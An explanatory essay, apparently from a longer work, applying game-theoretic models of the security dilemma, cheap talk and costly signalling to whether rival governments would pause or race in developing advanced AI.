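Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show that a tiny error in observation can keep such a chain going forever. In their model, two countries are unsure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. This depends on a common fact, which Acharya and Ramsay interpret as the balance between offensive and defensive military technology. Both countries observe it, at least one of them with a small error. Acharya and Ramsay think this kind of uncertainty fits the First World War, when the question was whether technology favored offense or defense, better than the Second, when the question was what Germany wanted.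 In AI, the common fact would be how dangerous it is to race.

If the largest possible error is ξ, a country whose evidence is more than ξ above the threshold for a stag hunt is certain that the game is a stag hunt. Above 2ξ, it is also certain that its rival is certain, and above 3ξ, it is certain that its rival is certain that it is certain. Yet Acharya and Ramsay prove that neither country ever cooperates, however strong its evidence and however small the error.

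Their condition is that racing must save a country more when its rival races than it costs when its rival pauses. The matching type at 20 percent meets it, since racing saves it 2 against a racing rival and costs it 1 against a pausing one. Such a country cooperates only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. It must therefore be two-thirds sure that its rival's evidence is good enough, two-thirds sure that its rival is two-thirds sure of the same about it, and so on. In general, if p is the confidence that a country needs, its own evidence must be at least

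**nξ(2p − 1) − 2ξ(1 − p)**

to satisfy this requirement through level n, counting from zero. When p is two-thirds, each further level needs evidence stronger by a third of ξ. A country whose evidence is 10ξ above the line satisfies the first 33 requirements and fails the next. No amount of evidence satisfies them all.

Acharya and Ramsay treat the endless levels of belief as a metaphor for suspicion about how others see one's own intentions, not as a description of how leaders reason. Their result depends on the payoffs within the stag hunt staying fixed however strong the evidence becomes. In the AI game, stronger evidence of danger makes racing less attractive. At 30 percent, racing leaves a state 1 better off than pausing if its rival races and 2 worse off if its rival pauses, so their condition fails. This is why racing spread only as far as 25 percent in the global game. Acharya and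 Ramsay note that cooperation becomes possible when their condition fails, and in one such example countries cooperate once their evidence is about 2.2ξ above the line.

Communication does little to help in their model. Before acting, the countries can make announcements that don't directly affect their payoffs. If one country can send any of a finite number of messages, both still defect. If both can choose between two messages, they still defect, provided that the loss from racing against a pausing rival is less than a seventh of what racing saves against a racing rival. The proof requires this threshold. For the matching type at 20 percent the ratio is half, so the result does not settle that case. Every country wants its rival to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. A country that intends to defect will therefore send whichever message makes cooperation most likely, so its message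 is not useful evidence of its plans.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) reached a more hopeful result about talk in a model where countries differ in their private costs of arming. These differences affect countries' incentives enough for their messages to reveal something, whereas the countries in Acharya and Ramsay's model differ only in what they have observed. Acharya and Ramsay have no general proof that talk always fails in their setting, and they suspect that costly signals would often work.

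### Could a joint assessment supply common knowledge?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that states will have reasons to accelerate until they design ways to coordinate based on "a common knowledge of the global risks". They add that the United States and China would need to share information and verify each other's commitments. Their model cannot test the claim about common knowledge, because it assumes that both countries see the risks the same way.

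Pausing does not strictly require common knowledge. In the example with secret tests, there is an equilibrium in which alarmed states pause and reassured states race, although neither knows the other's result. An alarmed state thinks there is a 32 percent chance that its rival was reassured and will race, but its own estimate of catastrophic risk, also 32 percent, is high enough that it pauses anyway. States that greatly fear catastrophe can therefore pause with limited knowledge of each other. For a matching type, whose risk estimate is between 10 and 25 percent, beliefs about beliefs matter much more, and something close to common knowledge may be necessary.

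Common knowledge would not be enough either, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium for two matching types, and two yielding types would still have to settle which of them gives way. Common knowledge that the risk is low puts both states in a prisoner's dilemma.

A joint scientific assessment could still help considerably. If the two governments ran the tests together, each would see the results and know that the other had seen them, which is about as close to common knowledge as states can get. In the example, secret tests lead to a mutual pause at most 34 percent of the time. Pooling the results would raise this to as much as 66 percent, because the two states would become matching types in every meeting where one test was alarming and the other reassuring. The remaining 34 percent of meetings would still end in a race, which both states would enter with more confidence. An assessment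 that found little danger would have the same effect on a larger scale.

Nuclear arms control offers some precedent, since ideas developed by American specialists spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But agreement among scientists does not show that leaders accept the findings. A government may also withhold the most important results, either to hide its capabilities or to influence a joint report's conclusion. If its rival suspects this, the report makes the published evidence common knowledge but leaves doubt about what was withheld.

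A joint assessment also cannot show how bad each government considers a catastrophe. Suppose both sign a report that puts the risk at 32 percent. A government that counts catastrophe as a loss of 10 is a matching type at that level and prefers to pause if its rival does. One that counts it as a loss of 2 still gains 0.36 by racing alone, so it remains a committed racer even though it signed the same report.

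## What words alone can reveal

Each government could tell the other how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. As in Acharya and Ramsay's model, every type wants its rival to pause, even if it plans to race. In the assurance version, a matching type that intends to race gets −1 if its rival pauses and −2 if its rival races, while a committed racer gets 0.5 and −0.5. If this leads all types to say the same thing, the rival learns nothing.

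### Aumann's argument

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann applied this reasoning to agreements. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reproduces his example, a stag hunt. If both players cooperate, each gets 9. If neither cooperates, each gets 7. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8.

Suppose the players agree beforehand to cooperate. Each wants the other to cooperate, whether or not they mean to keep the agreement themselves, because the other's cooperation raises the payoff from 0 to 9 for a player who keeps it and from 7 to 8 for a player who breaks it. If the agreement has any effect, it makes the other player more likely to cooperate, so honest and dishonest players alike would enter it. Agreeing is therefore no evidence of what a player will do. Cooperating makes sense only for a player who is at least seven-eighths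 sure that the other will cooperate, and a player who was less sure than that before the agreement should be no surer after it.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin took Aumann's criticism seriously but suspected that talk would work anyway. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, explain the disagreement with two terms. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. A matching type's promise to pause is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling if the speaker chose an action before speaking, but thought it unclear whether the criticism held if the speaker chose afterwards.

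Charness tested this on students in Barcelona. In three versions of the stag hunt, both players cooperated in 86 percent of pairs when one of them could first send a written message, and in 13 to 21 percent when neither could. When the sender had to choose an action before writing, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of messages promised cooperation, but only 12 percent of the senders who made that promise kept it. Talk can evidently help people cooperate when they know they are in a stag hunt. But the students knew each other's payoffs, so they didn't have to worry that a promise came from a committed racer.

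Baliga and Morris prove a version of Aumann's argument for games with hidden types. If only one side speaks, the listener has two possible actions, and every type of speaker wants the listener to take the same one, then no message changes what the listener does. If one message made the listener more likely to pause, every type would send it. The result also holds when the listener's type is hidden, provided the two types are independent. It doesn't require stag hunt payoffs, so it also applies to chicken. Truthful talk would become possible if a committed racer preferred its rival to race too, but Acharya and Ramsay find it hard to make sense of such a preference between states.

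### How talk can work when both sides speak

Baliga and Sjöström found a way round the problem in their 2004 model of an arms race, where each state sends one message, "hawk" or "dove", before choosing whether to race. They prove that a plan for bolder states to say "hawk" and more fearful ones to say "dove" fails, and that every state ends up racing. A "hawk" message would reveal a strong inclination to race and provoke the rival into racing, so the boldest states would rather say "dove".

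The plan that works divides states into three groups. "Very tough" states, which include the committed racers, say "dove". "Fairly tough" states, which fear catastrophe somewhat more, say "hawk". "Normal" states, which fear it most, sincerely say "dove".

In the earlier arms-race example, where a catastrophe and second place each meant a loss of 10, estimates of the risk were spread evenly from 0 to 80 percent, and every state raced although only 1.25 percent were committed racers. Under Baliga and Sjöström's equations, the very tough states in that example are those that put the risk below 12.0 percent, and they make up 15 percent of all states. The fairly tough states, between 12.0 and 17.2 percent, make up 7 percent, and the normal states make up the other 78 percent. The table shows what happens in each pairing of these kinds.

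| | Rival very tough (says "dove") | Rival fairly tough (says "hawk") | Rival normal (says "dove") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State very tough** (says "dove") | Both race | Both race | State races, rival pauses |
| **State fairly tough** (says "hawk") | Both race | Both pause | Both race |
| **State normal** (says "dove") | State pauses, rival races | Both race | Both pause |

If both states say "hawk", both pause, because each has revealed that it is a matching type. If the messages differ, both race. If both say "dove", normal states pause and very tough states race.

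A state that says "dove" has a better chance that its rival will pause, but it cannot tell a normal rival from a very tough one. A state that says "hawk" will usually face a racing rival, but it will know what the rival will do and can do the same. All types want the rival to pause, as Aumann said, but they differ in how much they value knowing what the rival will do. The next table gives the expected payoffs of one state from each group. "Match" means pausing if the rival also said "hawk" and racing otherwise.

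| Estimate of the risk | Say "dove", then race | Say "hawk", then match | Say "dove", then pause unless the rival said "hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (very tough) | **−0.42** | −0.47 | −1.53 |
| 15% (fairly tough) | −1.42 | **−1.40** | −1.59 |
| 40% (normal) | −3.92 | −3.74 | **−1.76** |

The very tough state would race against almost anyone, so it mainly wants its rival to pause. The normal state finds racing so dangerous that it would rather risk being exploited than say "hawk" and race most of the time. The state in the middle dislikes both outcomes enough to want to avoid a mismatch. It gains only slightly from saying "hawk", so even a small diplomatic penalty for sounding hostile could outweigh the gain.

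The messages stop the contagion by ruling out a middle range of risk estimates. Without talk, racing spread because there was always another state only slightly more cautious than the last. After two "dove" messages, each side knows that the other's estimate is not between 12.0 and 17.2 percent. The chance of facing a very tough rival is then 16 percent, which is enough to make a state race only if it puts the risk below 16.8 percent. Every state with an estimate between 12.0 and 16.8 percent has said "hawk", so the racing spreads no further.

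In this example, talk reduces the chance of a mutual race from 100 percent to 14 percent. Both states pause in 62 percent of meetings, and in 23 percent a very tough state races while a normal one pauses. Baliga and Sjöström show that any equilibrium where talk prevents some racing must include some exploitation, because a committed racer will never reveal that it is one. All types still do better than if everyone raced.

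A listener learns almost nothing from a "dove" message. It rules out only fairly tough speakers, so the listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is very tough rises from 15 to 16 percent. A "hawk" message proves that the speaker is not a committed racer.

The plan works only if committed racers are rare. If they were one state in 8,000, both states would pause in 95 percent of meetings, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that this share approaches 100 percent as committed racers disappear. With the other numbers unchanged, the plan fails once committed racers exceed about 7.6 percent of states, so it can't help a government that puts the chance of facing one near one-half. The two states must also agree on what the words mean. The same two messages support a second equilibrium, in which nearly half of all states say "hawk" and both sides pause only 49 percent of the time, and there is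 always an equilibrium in which both states ignore the messages.

### Sincere and insincere doves

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three groups with attempts at arms control, which they count as cheap talk because no world court could enforce the agreements. In 1912 Britain hoped that friendly conversation could prevent a race with Germany in Dreadnought battleships. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", a year's pause in building, for 1913. Baliga and Sjöström describe Britain as a sincere dove, which would arm only if Germany did not seem conciliatory. Germany took a hawkish line, and the race went ahead.

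In 1935 Britain tried much the same approach, and Germany accepted a naval accord that limited its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily judge Hitler's military strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler was an insincere dove who signed treaties he did not intend to respect. The 1963 test ban treaty may have had sincere doves on both sides. President Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it, is cited as an example of a hawk willing to cooperate.

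In 1935 and 1963 the opening words were similar but the outcomes were opposite. The model predicts this when both the most and the least dangerous states say "dove". The 1912 case fits less well because the model, taken literally, implies that Germany would have held back if Britain had sounded hawkish too, which is hard to believe. Baliga and Sjöström also classify each government by what it did later, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it.

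### Feigned indifference

In a game of chicken, a concerned state gains by sounding unafraid. Suppose only committed racers declared that they would race whatever happened. A yielding rival that heard this would back down, so every yielding state would make the same declaration. Because every type would make it, hearing the declaration would leave a prior of 0.2 unchanged.

An admission of fear is easier to believe than a boast, because no type of state gains by falsely admitting fear to a yielding rival. But the admission encourages the rival to race, so a yielding state has good reason to keep quiet. A listener should therefore give little weight to a rival's boasts and should not treat its silence about danger as a sign of confidence. A matching rival would respond to a boast by racing, so a government that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces doesn't know whether to exaggerate its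 fear or hide it.

Two yielding states can still use words to decide who gives way, even if neither reveals anything about its fear. They could announce "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, with one state getting priority if the announcements match and the other if they differ. Neither can rig the result if the other chooses at random. With the payoffs of the chicken example, a yielding state does better this way than in the symmetric equilibrium if the prior is below one-sixth. Above that, the state with priority meets committed racers too often. In practice, custom or relative size might serve the same purpose, since no government would settle an AI race by tossing a coin.

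Threats may reveal more if the listener can do more than race or pause. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models a threatened state that can also find new allies, build arms or strike first. He finds that diplomatic statements can then change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions, even if the statements don't directly affect payoffs. A state that would yield but claims to be committed to racing might frighten its rival into one of these responses instead of a pause. If this risk deters some states from bluffing, the remaining claims are better evidence of commitment. Baliga and Morris also construct an example in which talk conveys information once the listener has three actions, though they call such communication very fragile.

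### Exaggerated danger

A state can also lie about the technology itself. A trailing state should be the most tempted to give a false warning about a danger both sides face, because it gains time to catch up if the leader slows down.

In the earlier example with secret tests, a committed racer that learned of its rival's alarming result raised its estimate from 8 to 20 percent and became a matching type. Suppose this racer is the leader and has only the trailing state's word for the result. The trailing state loses nothing by inventing an alarming result, so it would do so every time its test was reassuring. The leader should expect this and stay at 8 percent, even if the warning is true. If the leader thought the trailing state would invent a result only half of those times, its estimate would rise to about 11 percent, just above the threshold of 10.

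To stop the leader with a false warning, the trailing state would have to make it believe both the warning and a promise to hold back. A matching type at 20 percent pauses only if it thinks its rival is less than one-third likely to race, and one at 11 percent pauses only if it is almost certain that its rival will pause.

The leader has a similar temptation, since it too would like its rival to pause. In chicken, each state would most like its rival to believe that a mutual race would be ruinous and that the state itself would race anyway. These claims are hard to believe together, because a state that expected ruin would usually fear it. A listener could believe both only by supposing that the speaker cared much less about a catastrophe or much more about winning.

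A warning deserves more weight when acting on it would hurt the speaker, for example when a leader calls for a halt that would stop its own project first. It also deserves more weight when the rival can repeat the experiment behind it, because the rival can then rely more on the evidence and less on the speaker's honesty. If the rival can't check the evidence, the speaker may need to give something up to be believed.

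### Voices from inside a country

Others besides governments also talk about AI risk. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds a third party to the game, such as a politician or a protest movement in country A. The third party knows the type of A's leader, but country B does not, and it can send one public message before both countries act. Everyone knows what the third party wants. Both kinds of third party want B to hold back, but a "provocateur" wants A to be aggressive, while a "pacifist" wants A to hold back too.

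In games of complements, such as a stag hunt, only the provocateur can influence events. It speaks up when A's leader is a matching type who would otherwise pause but could be frightened into racing. B understands this and expects A to race, so B races unless it is a committed pauser, and A races because it expects B to. The provocateur's silence also does harm. Baliga and Sjöström compare it to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. B infers from it that A's leader is not one of these easily frightened types, and since all of those types would have paused if there had been no provocateur, B has more reason to expect A to race.

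In the assurance version with beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 60 percent, a provocateur raises the chance of a mutual race from 11 percent to 23 percent. Without a third party, each country races if it puts the risk below 20 percent. The provocateur speaks up if A's estimate is between 21 and 30 percent. A then races, and B races if its own estimate is below 40 percent. When the provocateur is silent, A races if its estimate is below 21 percent and B races if its estimate is below 22 percent. Leaders of every type in both countries, including committed racers, would be better off without the provocateur. A pacifist has no effect in this game because it would send the calming message whatever it knew.

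In games of substitutes, such as chicken, only the pacifist has any influence. The pacifist organises what Baliga and Sjöström call a "peace rally" when A's leader would otherwise race but could be made to back down. B learns from the rally that A will pause, which encourages B to race, and A gives way because it expects this. Baliga and Sjöström see a similar spirit in Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, even if that meant giving in to communism. The pacifist's presence benefits B and harms A's leader.

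The pacifist may or may not make a mutual race less likely. In the chicken example with beliefs from 0 to 70 percent, the pacifist holds a rally if A's estimate is between 29 and 34 percent, and the chance of a mutual race falls from 25 percent to 21 percent. B races more often than before, and A races less often.

Campaigners who want their own government to stop developing advanced AI correspond to the pacifist, and hawkish advisers or companies that want it to race while its rival holds back correspond to the provocateur. If the two governments are matching types, the result for complements applies, so the hawks can start a race and the campaigners cannot calm one by revealing what their leader is like. If the governments are yielding types, the result for substitutes applies, so the campaigners can make their own side give way and the hawks' messages have no effect. In AI there is a lot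 of doubt about which game the countries are in, and Baliga and Sjöström find that both results survive only a little.

The model's third party also knows nothing about the danger that the governments don't already know. Scientists who warn about AI may have evidence of their own that could change a government's estimate of the risk in either game. Their warnings would then work by changing what the government wants, which the model does not allow.

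## Costly signals of concern and what they are worth

A government whose rival doubts its statements of concern can still act in ways that a committed racer would not. Such an action is a costly signal, which reveals a state's type because other types would lose or risk too much by copying it. The signal has to be large enough to deter a committed racer from copying it but small enough for a concerned state to bear. Even then, it helps only if the rival responds by pausing, and a rival that would otherwise have yielded may race instead.

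### Building trust in two rounds

Andrew Kydd gave the standard account of such signals in a 2000 article and in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his game, each of two states is either a security seeker, with stag-hunt preferences like a matching type, or an expansionist, with prisoner's-dilemma preferences like a committed racer. Neither knows which kind the other is. They play two rounds, and each sees the other's first move before making its second. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, so a small α means little is at stake in the first round.

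Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the game with these second-round payoffs:

| Outcome for the state | Security seeker | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates alone | −1 | −1 |

Reassurance works if security seekers cooperate in the first round and expansionists do not. Each side then knows the other's type, so two security seekers cooperate in the second round and all other pairs defect. Let t be each side's trust, the probability it assigns to the other side being a security seeker.

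An expansionist that defects at once can expect 2αt. If it pretends to be a security seeker, it expects α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second, when it exploits the trust it has won. It prefers to defect at once if

**α ≥ 2t**

A security seeker that cooperates expects α(3t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second. If it defects, it expects αt and then nothing, because its rival takes it for an expansionist. It will take the risk if

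**α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t**

Both conditions hold for any α between two-thirds and 2 when t is one-third, but only for α between 0.2 and 0.25 when t is 0.1. A suitable first step exists at every level of trust above zero, which is why Kydd concluded that security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other. But with less trust, the step has to be smaller and the margin for error narrows. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that a government could ever choose a step that precisely.

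The "cost" in this game is really a risk. A security seeker that cooperates and meets another security seeker loses nothing by it.

### How large a first step an AI race would need

The same reasoning applies to the assurance version of the AI race. Suppose two states first decide whether to hold back on something limited, such as one class of training runs, and later decide whether to pause altogether. The matching type puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the committed racer puts it at 5 percent, with the same payoffs as before. If p is the prior, the first stage separates them when

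**(1 − p) / (0.5 + 3p) ≤ α ≤ 2(1 − p) / (3p − 1)**

The lower limit keeps the committed racer from pausing in the first stage just to exploit its rival in the second. The upper limit keeps the first stage from being too dangerous for the matching type, and applies only when p is above one-third.

| Prior | Smallest first stage that a committed racer won't copy | Largest first stage that a matching type will risk |
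|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35% of the main stage | 600% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 200% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 12% |

Fear of catastrophe makes the range much wider than in Yoder and Haynes's example. Even at very high priors, its top is at least 3.5 times its bottom. A matching type gains 2 when a mutual race becomes a mutual pause, while a committed racer gains only 1 when it wins a matching rival's trust and races alone. If the rival turns out to be racing, a matching type that paused loses 2 and a committed racer that paused loses 3.5. The matching type loses less because it placed little value on the race it missed.

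At a prior of 0.5, if the first stage were one-third the size of the main one, every state that put the risk above 10 percent would pause in the first stage and every state that put it lower would race.

These figures assume that the first stage does not affect the second. In AI, a state that cheated early might keep its lead, so a step that looks small could carry much of the risk of the full pause. A signal of the right size may also do harm. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), which models generations that each have only a noisy memory of the last encounter, likewise finds that costly reassurance works in a middle range of costs. It also finds that the same messages that prevent unnecessary wars can entrench a stalemate once violence has begun.

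### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American government expected Soviet leaders to cheat on any agreement they signed. Kydd regards the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles on both sides, as the first important costly signal. Gorbachev then withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, announced troop cuts at the United Nations in 1988, and decided in 1989 to let the countries of eastern Europe go their own way.

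The steps grew larger as trust grew, as they should under the model. An expansionist Soviet Union might have given up some missiles to lower the West's guard, but it would hardly have given up eastern Europe, because control of territory was the kind of thing it would have been trying to gain.

When Gorbachev sought to reassure other states, the Soviet Union's decline gave him an advantage that a leading AI power would lack. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is hardest for a rising state. While such a state is weak, it has reason to behave well even if its aims are hostile, because others could still stop its rise, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it will do once it is strong. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions was what one would expect from either a friendly state or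 a patient rival. Other states worry less about the future intentions of a declining power because they will become less vulnerable to it.

### The game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and assigned each one a type, "benign" or "hostile". Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for defecting alone, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. The first-round stakes varied from one-fifth of these amounts to double. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were, earning 50 cents for a correct guess.

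The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Players also trusted the costlier signals more. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

But benign pairs cooperated far less than the model predicted. It implied that they would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of 18 combinations of stakes and trust. With all levels of trust combined, the best rate for any stakes was just over 40 percent. At the highest level of trust, the best rate was 54 percent. At the lowest, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even with moderate stakes, which conflicts with Kydd's view that initial mistrust need not matter.

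Some of this caution cost the players money. Yoder and Haynes used players' actual behavior to work out when a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, and found that benign players defected in 43 percent of those cases. In one high-trust condition, cooperating earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65. Defectors also judged their partners correctly less often, 65 percent of the time compared with 79 percent for cooperators.

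Governments have more time and expertise than students playing for a dollar, so they might read signals better, but they have no experimenter to tell them the true odds. If leaders resemble these players, a signal that would suffice in theory may leave too much doubt in practice. A matching type that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent will pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

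### What proof of concern is worth

Suppose that only a concerned state could prove its concern, and that the proof were free. In the assurance version with a prior of 0.5, every state races without such proof, and a matching type gets −2. With proof, two matching types recognise each other and can pause together for a payoff of 0. A matching type still races against committed racers, so its expected payoff is −1. The proof is worth 1 to a matching type, or 2(1 − p) for any prior p above one-third.

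If only one of them offers proof, it gains nothing, because trust has to run both ways.

When one state is trusted less than its rival, it should be the one to prove its type, because its proof alone can let both pause. In an earlier example, everyone thought state A had a 0.2 chance of being a committed racer and state B a 0.4 chance, and both raced. If B is a matching type and proves it, A can pause, and so can B, which never had much doubt about A. B's expected payoff rises from −2 to −0.8, and a matching A's rises from −2 to 0. Proof from A would have changed nothing, because A would still have doubted B enough to race.

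In chicken, proof can do harm. At a prior of 0.2, a yielding state expects −1/3 in the symmetric equilibrium. If state A alone proves that it is a yielding type, three equilibria are possible:

- B races whatever its type, and A gives way and gets −1.
- A and a yielding B both randomise, and A gets −1/3 as before.
- A races, and B gives way unless it is a committed racer, so A expects 0.2.

Proving its concern does not help A bring about the third equilibrium, and a rival that has just learned A is afraid may well expect the first. If B instead mistook A for a committed racer, a yielding B would certainly back down and A would get 0.2. That equals the best result A could get from honesty, without the risk of the other outcomes. At a prior of 0.5, honesty is even worse for A, because a player of the yielding type then always gives way to an unknown rival. If B knew A was that type, B would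 always race, and A's payoff would fall from −0.5 to −1.

In the chicken version with a prior of 0.2, two yielding states that both prove their concern know they are playing chicken with each other. Each then does slightly worse than before if they randomise, because doubt about the other's concern no longer makes them careful, but slightly better if they have a fair way to settle who yields.

The table shows how proof changes a concerned state's expected payoff.

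| Situation | It alone proves its concern | Both prove their concern |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance, prior 0.5 on both sides | 0 | +1 |
| Assurance, prior 0.2 on both sides | 0 | +0.4 |
| Assurance, 0.4 doubt about this state and 0.2 about its rival | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Chicken, prior 0.2 on both sides | −0.67, 0 or +0.53 | −0.13, or +0.13 with a fair rule for who yields |

(In the second row, matching types already pause. Joint proof still helps because it warns them when they face a committed racer.)

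A matching state should therefore reveal its concern alone if its rival's doubt is the only obstacle to a pause, and together with its rival if both have serious doubts. A yielding state should hide its concern unless both sides will reveal at the same time and have already agreed how to decide which of them yields. Timing matters in chicken because each state wants the other to reveal first. In the assurance version, neither state has anything to fear from revealing first, but a state that reveals alone may gain nothing.

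Yoder similarly distinguishes reassurance, in which states play down the conflict between their goals, from coercive bargaining, in which they exaggerate it. A state has reason to reassure only if a distrustful rival can protect itself in ways that hurt the state. A matching rival does this by racing, but a yielding rival protects itself by backing down, which is what the state wants.

### Spending money and staking it

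Credible signals are usually costly, and the form of the cost matters. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could promise not to abuse an overwhelming lead in AI, distinguishes four kinds of cost. A sunk cost is incurred now, whatever happens later. An installment cost is similar but falls due in the future. Tying hands means arranging to suffer a penalty, such as voters' anger, for breaking a promise. A reducible cost is incurred now, but the state can recover it by keeping its word, like a deposit.

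In the paper's model, state A is about to gain the lead and is either restrained or aggressive. Before it does, state B must decide whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. An aggressive A would gain V by exploiting its lead. Sunk and installment costs fail as signals of restraint here because winning B's trust lets either type of A avoid the war, but an aggressive A also gets V, so it will accept any signaling cost that a restrained A would accept.

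This result does not carry over to a hidden fear of catastrophe. In the assurance version, a committed racer that wins a matching rival's trust gets to race alone instead of in a mutual race, which improves its payoff by 1. Its catastrophic-risk belief cancels out, since it races in both cases. A matching type that wins the same trust exchanges a mutual race for a mutual pause and gains ten times its catastrophic-risk belief, or 2 at a belief of 20 percent. It gets this benefit only if the rival is also a matching type. A sunk cost therefore separates the two if it lies between

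**1 − p and 2(1 − p)**

At a prior of 0.5, a committed racer would sacrifice at most 0.5 to gain its rival's trust, while a state that matches its rival's choice would sacrifice up to 1. A large enough sacrifice can prove that a state is afraid, because a frightened state has more to gain from a pause.

The argument fails if the committed racer races because it values a lead highly rather than because it thinks the risk is low. Suppose a state also puts the risk at 20 percent but values a clear lead at 5. It gets 3 from racing alone, so it is a committed racer. Its rival's trust is worth up to 5 to it, so it would easily outspend the matching type. This state is another version of the aggressive state in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A sunk cost can therefore show that a government isn't complacent about AI, but that government may still want a lead enough to race whatever its rival does.

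Penalties and deposits work differently, in both settings. In the paper's model, if the penalty for exploiting the lead is at least V, even an aggressive state keeps its promise. B can then refrain from war without having learned anything about A's type. (For the penalty to reveal the type as well, an aggressive state would have to prefer an early war to leaving its lead unused, and the penalty would have to be at least V + c.)

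In the assurance version, the committed racer gains 0.5 by racing against a rival that pauses. A deposit of slightly more than 0.5, forfeited by any state that races, would remove this gain and give the committed racer the preferences of a matching type. If both states made such deposits, they could pause without knowing anything about each other's fears. The payoff to a matching type otherwise in a universal race would rise from −2 to 0, twice the improvement that proof of concern would bring at a prior of 0.5. The committed racer's payoff would rise from −0.5 to 0, so it would also have reason to join. However, mutual racing would remain an equilibrium unless the deposit were above 3.5.

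Deposits are less promising in chicken. If both sides deposited more than 1, every type would do best to pause. But a committed racer does better without such an arrangement, so a state that refused to join would look like a committed racer. Its rival would then back down, which gives yielding states a reason to refuse too. A state that made the deposit alone would reveal that it was going to pause, so its rival would race.

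Penalties that depend on public opinion are probably weaker for promises of restraint than for threats. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. Voters could plausibly forgive a president who had promised to pause AI development and then resumed it to stay ahead of a rival.

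### When the prize or the belief changes

*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two problems that could defeat any of these signals. The first, the power-shift problem, is that a cost that seems large today may be trivial to a state made rich and powerful by AI. The second, the type-shift problem, is that the state may change, because new leaders take over or the old ones want more as their power grows.

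Both carry over to fear of catastrophe. If the value of a clear lead rose from 1 to 5, the deposit needed to restrain a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent would rise from 0.5 to 4.5. A state at 20 percent, previously a matching type, would become a committed racer even though its estimate of the risk had not changed. Only states that put the risk above 50 percent would not be committed racers.

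In the model of type shifts, B refrains from war only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is at most c divided by B's loss from being exploited. In the assurance version, the corresponding limit for a matching type at 20 percent is one-third, so a rival's proof of concern is worthless if the rival is more than one-third likely to become a committed racer before the main decision.

Beliefs about AI could change at least that fast. In the earlier example with secret tests, a state at 20 percent had an even chance of getting a reassuring result and becoming a committed racer. If its rival expected it to run another secret test, nothing it did beforehand would be convincing enough. Joint tests would remove this worry, because neither state could lose its fear in secret.

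### What an unconcerned state would not copy

Several of the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* would reveal little about how much a government fears catastrophe. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Another is to build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These measures address a rival's fear of being dominated. A government that thought AI perfectly safe could adopt them and keep racing, although they might still help if they made its rival less afraid of coming second.

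The paper's proposal for computing power is more relevant. A state could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. One risk raised in the paper is that a state with an overwhelming advantage might take the chips back by force or no longer need them. A promise to pause would be easier to enforce this way than a promise about how to use a victory, because the host could act while the race was still undecided. A state that broke the pause would also lose some of the chips it needed to race.

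Spending on safety research seems the most natural proof of concern. Suppose a programme would halve the chance of a catastrophe caused by a state's own project. Ignoring any effect on its rival, a state that means to race and puts the risk at 20 percent would value the programme at 1, and one that puts it at 5 percent would value it at 0.25. At a price of 0.6, only the more fearful state would buy it for its own sake. But success would lower that state's estimate of the risk to 10 percent, which is the threshold for a committed racer. If the programme reduced the risk any further, the state would have proved its concern but also removed its reason to pause. A rival might find such a programme more alarming than reassuring, unless it received the results too.

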